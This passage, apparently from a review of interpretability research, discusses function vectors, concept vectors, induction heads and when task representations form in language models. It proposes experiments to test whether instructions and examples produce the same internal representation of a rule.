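The two prompts about Egypt differ in length, layout and wording as well as in whether they state the rule. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) show in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that such differences can matter a lot. They extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, from examples in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal, or about as dissimilar as two unrelated vectors.

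They also looked for heads whose activity stayed similar for the same relation across formats, and summed those heads' outputs into what they call concept vectors. In each of four Llama and Qwen models, at most 4 of the top 20 heads for concept vectors were also among the top 20 for function vectors.

One test gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". The researchers tried to push the model towards the English opposite. A function vector from open questions in English made "sweet" much more likely. One from French questions made the beginnings of French words more likely, and one from multiple-choice questions made an opening bracket more likely. Concept vectors from all three formats made "sweet" more likely.

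Llama therefore had a representation of "opposite" that was fairly independent of format, but different heads contributed most to its answers. Concept vectors generally had weaker effects than function vectors from a matching format, and almost no effect in prompts without examples.

This makes the result on instructions harder to interpret. If two sets of examples can produce nearly unrelated function vectors, a difference between the vectors from instructions and examples may have little to do with whether the model was told the task or shown it. Opiełka and colleagues did not test instructions. An experimenter could extract concept vectors from instructions and check whether they match those from examples.

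### When the task representation forms

The result may also depend on where in the prompt researchers look. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tracked task representations in Google's Gemma 3 models through prompts with up to 32 examples. They copied the activity at one token into the matching token of a prompt with no examples, then checked whether the model did the task.

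This usually worked only for the colon just before the answer. Activity from other tokens that every example shared, such as the "Q" before each question, mostly failed to transfer the task. Yet once the prompt contained one full example, a simple classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the examples showed from the activity at almost any of these tokens. The classifier could have relied partly on differences in vocabulary between tasks, but it also did well on tasks that shared a vocabulary.

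The information was present long before it could make the model do the task. This matters for any claim that a model "represents" a rule, because a researcher may detect a rule in the model's activity where it has little influence on the answer. Davidson and colleagues compared instructions and examples only at the last token, so the states earlier in the prompt may be more similar or less similar than those at the last token.

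More examples made the copied activity more effective on 12 of the 14 tasks. The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models got better at counting with more examples, but the copied activity recovered less than half of that accuracy. It also failed on prompts that combined several tasks, where the models usually gave only the first answer. Li and colleagues found that representations of the later tasks formed at the commas before each answer.

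Other work gives reasons to doubt that one vector can stand for a whole task. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) cites a proof that vectors which are simply added can express only "rank-one" predictors, a very restricted kind of linear function. This limit is compatible with their success on capital cities if the vector only selects a kind of fact that the network already stores. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) warns that extracted vectors can be worse than trained ones, and so can mislead researchers about what such vectors do. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and two other methods on up to 36 models and found that their effects varied substantially.

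### Copying a repeated pattern

Function vectors concern the separate effects of examples and instructions. When the two conflict, simple copying may make the model more likely to follow the examples. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) explains the mechanism with the sequence "a b c a b". An attention head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each token, so the vector for "c" also records that "b" came before it. At the final "b", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the token that followed the earlier "b" and copies it, so the model predicts "c" regardless of what the tokens mean.

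Induction heads could explain why a model told to answer "USA" outputs "EU" after a script full of "EU". Every reply in the conversation follows the same marker, so when the marker appears again, an induction head can copy the text that followed it earlier. Camassa and Shiller suggest this explanation but did not look inside the models.

In experiments, disabling induction heads made language models worse at recognizing repeated patterns. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabled a small number of these heads in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, almost to the level of guessing. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that disabling more than three induction heads in Llama 3.1 8B stopped the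 model from detecting patterns.

Induction heads seem to matter much less when the answer requires more than copying. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them with the heads that produce function vectors in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The two sets hardly overlapped. On 19 tasks with ten examples each, disabling the function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with over a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads stayed active.

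Earlier studies attributed a larger role to induction heads, partly because they measured how much better a model predicts later words in a text than earlier ones. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads affect that measure. They also found that many function-vector heads begin training as induction heads and change later, so the two mechanisms may be related.

No study seems to have tested whether induction heads make a model abandon an instruction. Two studies examine a related conflict, in which the examples point away from the right answer to a question, not from a stated instruction. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) examines a small model, Pythia-1B, in which the labels shown in the examples override the meaning of the words. Replacing the activity in three layers raised the probability of the answer "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 for a control prompt. *Generalization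 Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes prompts whose examples all have the same answer, followed by a question with a different one. OLMo 3 7B tended to repeat the pattern, while the 32-billion-parameter version did the task more often.

A direct test would be to disable the induction heads in the "USA" and "EU" conversations and check whether the model returns to "USA". Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads would serve as a control. The model should also still answer "USA" when given only the instruction.

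Copying exact words is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Models also followed scripted translations into French when the user had asked for Russian, where each translation needed different French words. These examples may produce something closer to a function vector for "translate into French", which then competes with the instruction. Disabling the function-vector heads in the same conversations would help show which mechanism is responsible.

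### What a difference between heads can show

Some difference between the heads is unsurprising, because instructions and examples provide information about the task in different ways. Todd and colleagues found that the heads behind function vectors give most weight to the answers in the examples, such as "Tokyo" and "Santiago". An instruction contains no such answers, so a model has to get this information from words like "capital", and it may need other heads to do that. Both sets of heads can still pass the same information to later layers.

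There is some evidence that the processing of instructions and examples converges inside the model. Davidson and colleagues compared the activity that instructions and examples produced in the attention heads both kinds of prompt used, and found that it was generally more similar in later layers. Vectors derived from instructions and vectors derived from examples can also make a model do the same task when added at the same layer. Neither result establishes convergence, because similar activity in a few heads may not be what determines the answer, and two different internal states can lead to the same word.

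A shared state also wouldn't show that the model had understood the rule. In the prompt about Egypt, every city in the examples is both its country's capital and its largest city. A model that had seen those examples, or misread the instruction, could represent the task as "name the largest city" and still answer "Cairo". Its internal states in the two cases could match perfectly while both represented the wrong task. To test for this, a researcher could add each vector to a prompt that names only Australia, where the capital is Canberra and the largest city is Sydney.

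Even "Canberra" would be limited evidence, because the model learned that fact in pretraining and the vector only has to retrieve it. A function such as 20x − 13 would be a stricter test, and researchers could run the slope-changing test for tacit knowledge after each kind of prompt. Suppose the same change to the same state altered every answer correctly, whether the prompt gave the formula or the pairs. Then both prompts would have produced the same representation of the rule, and the model would have used it to answer.
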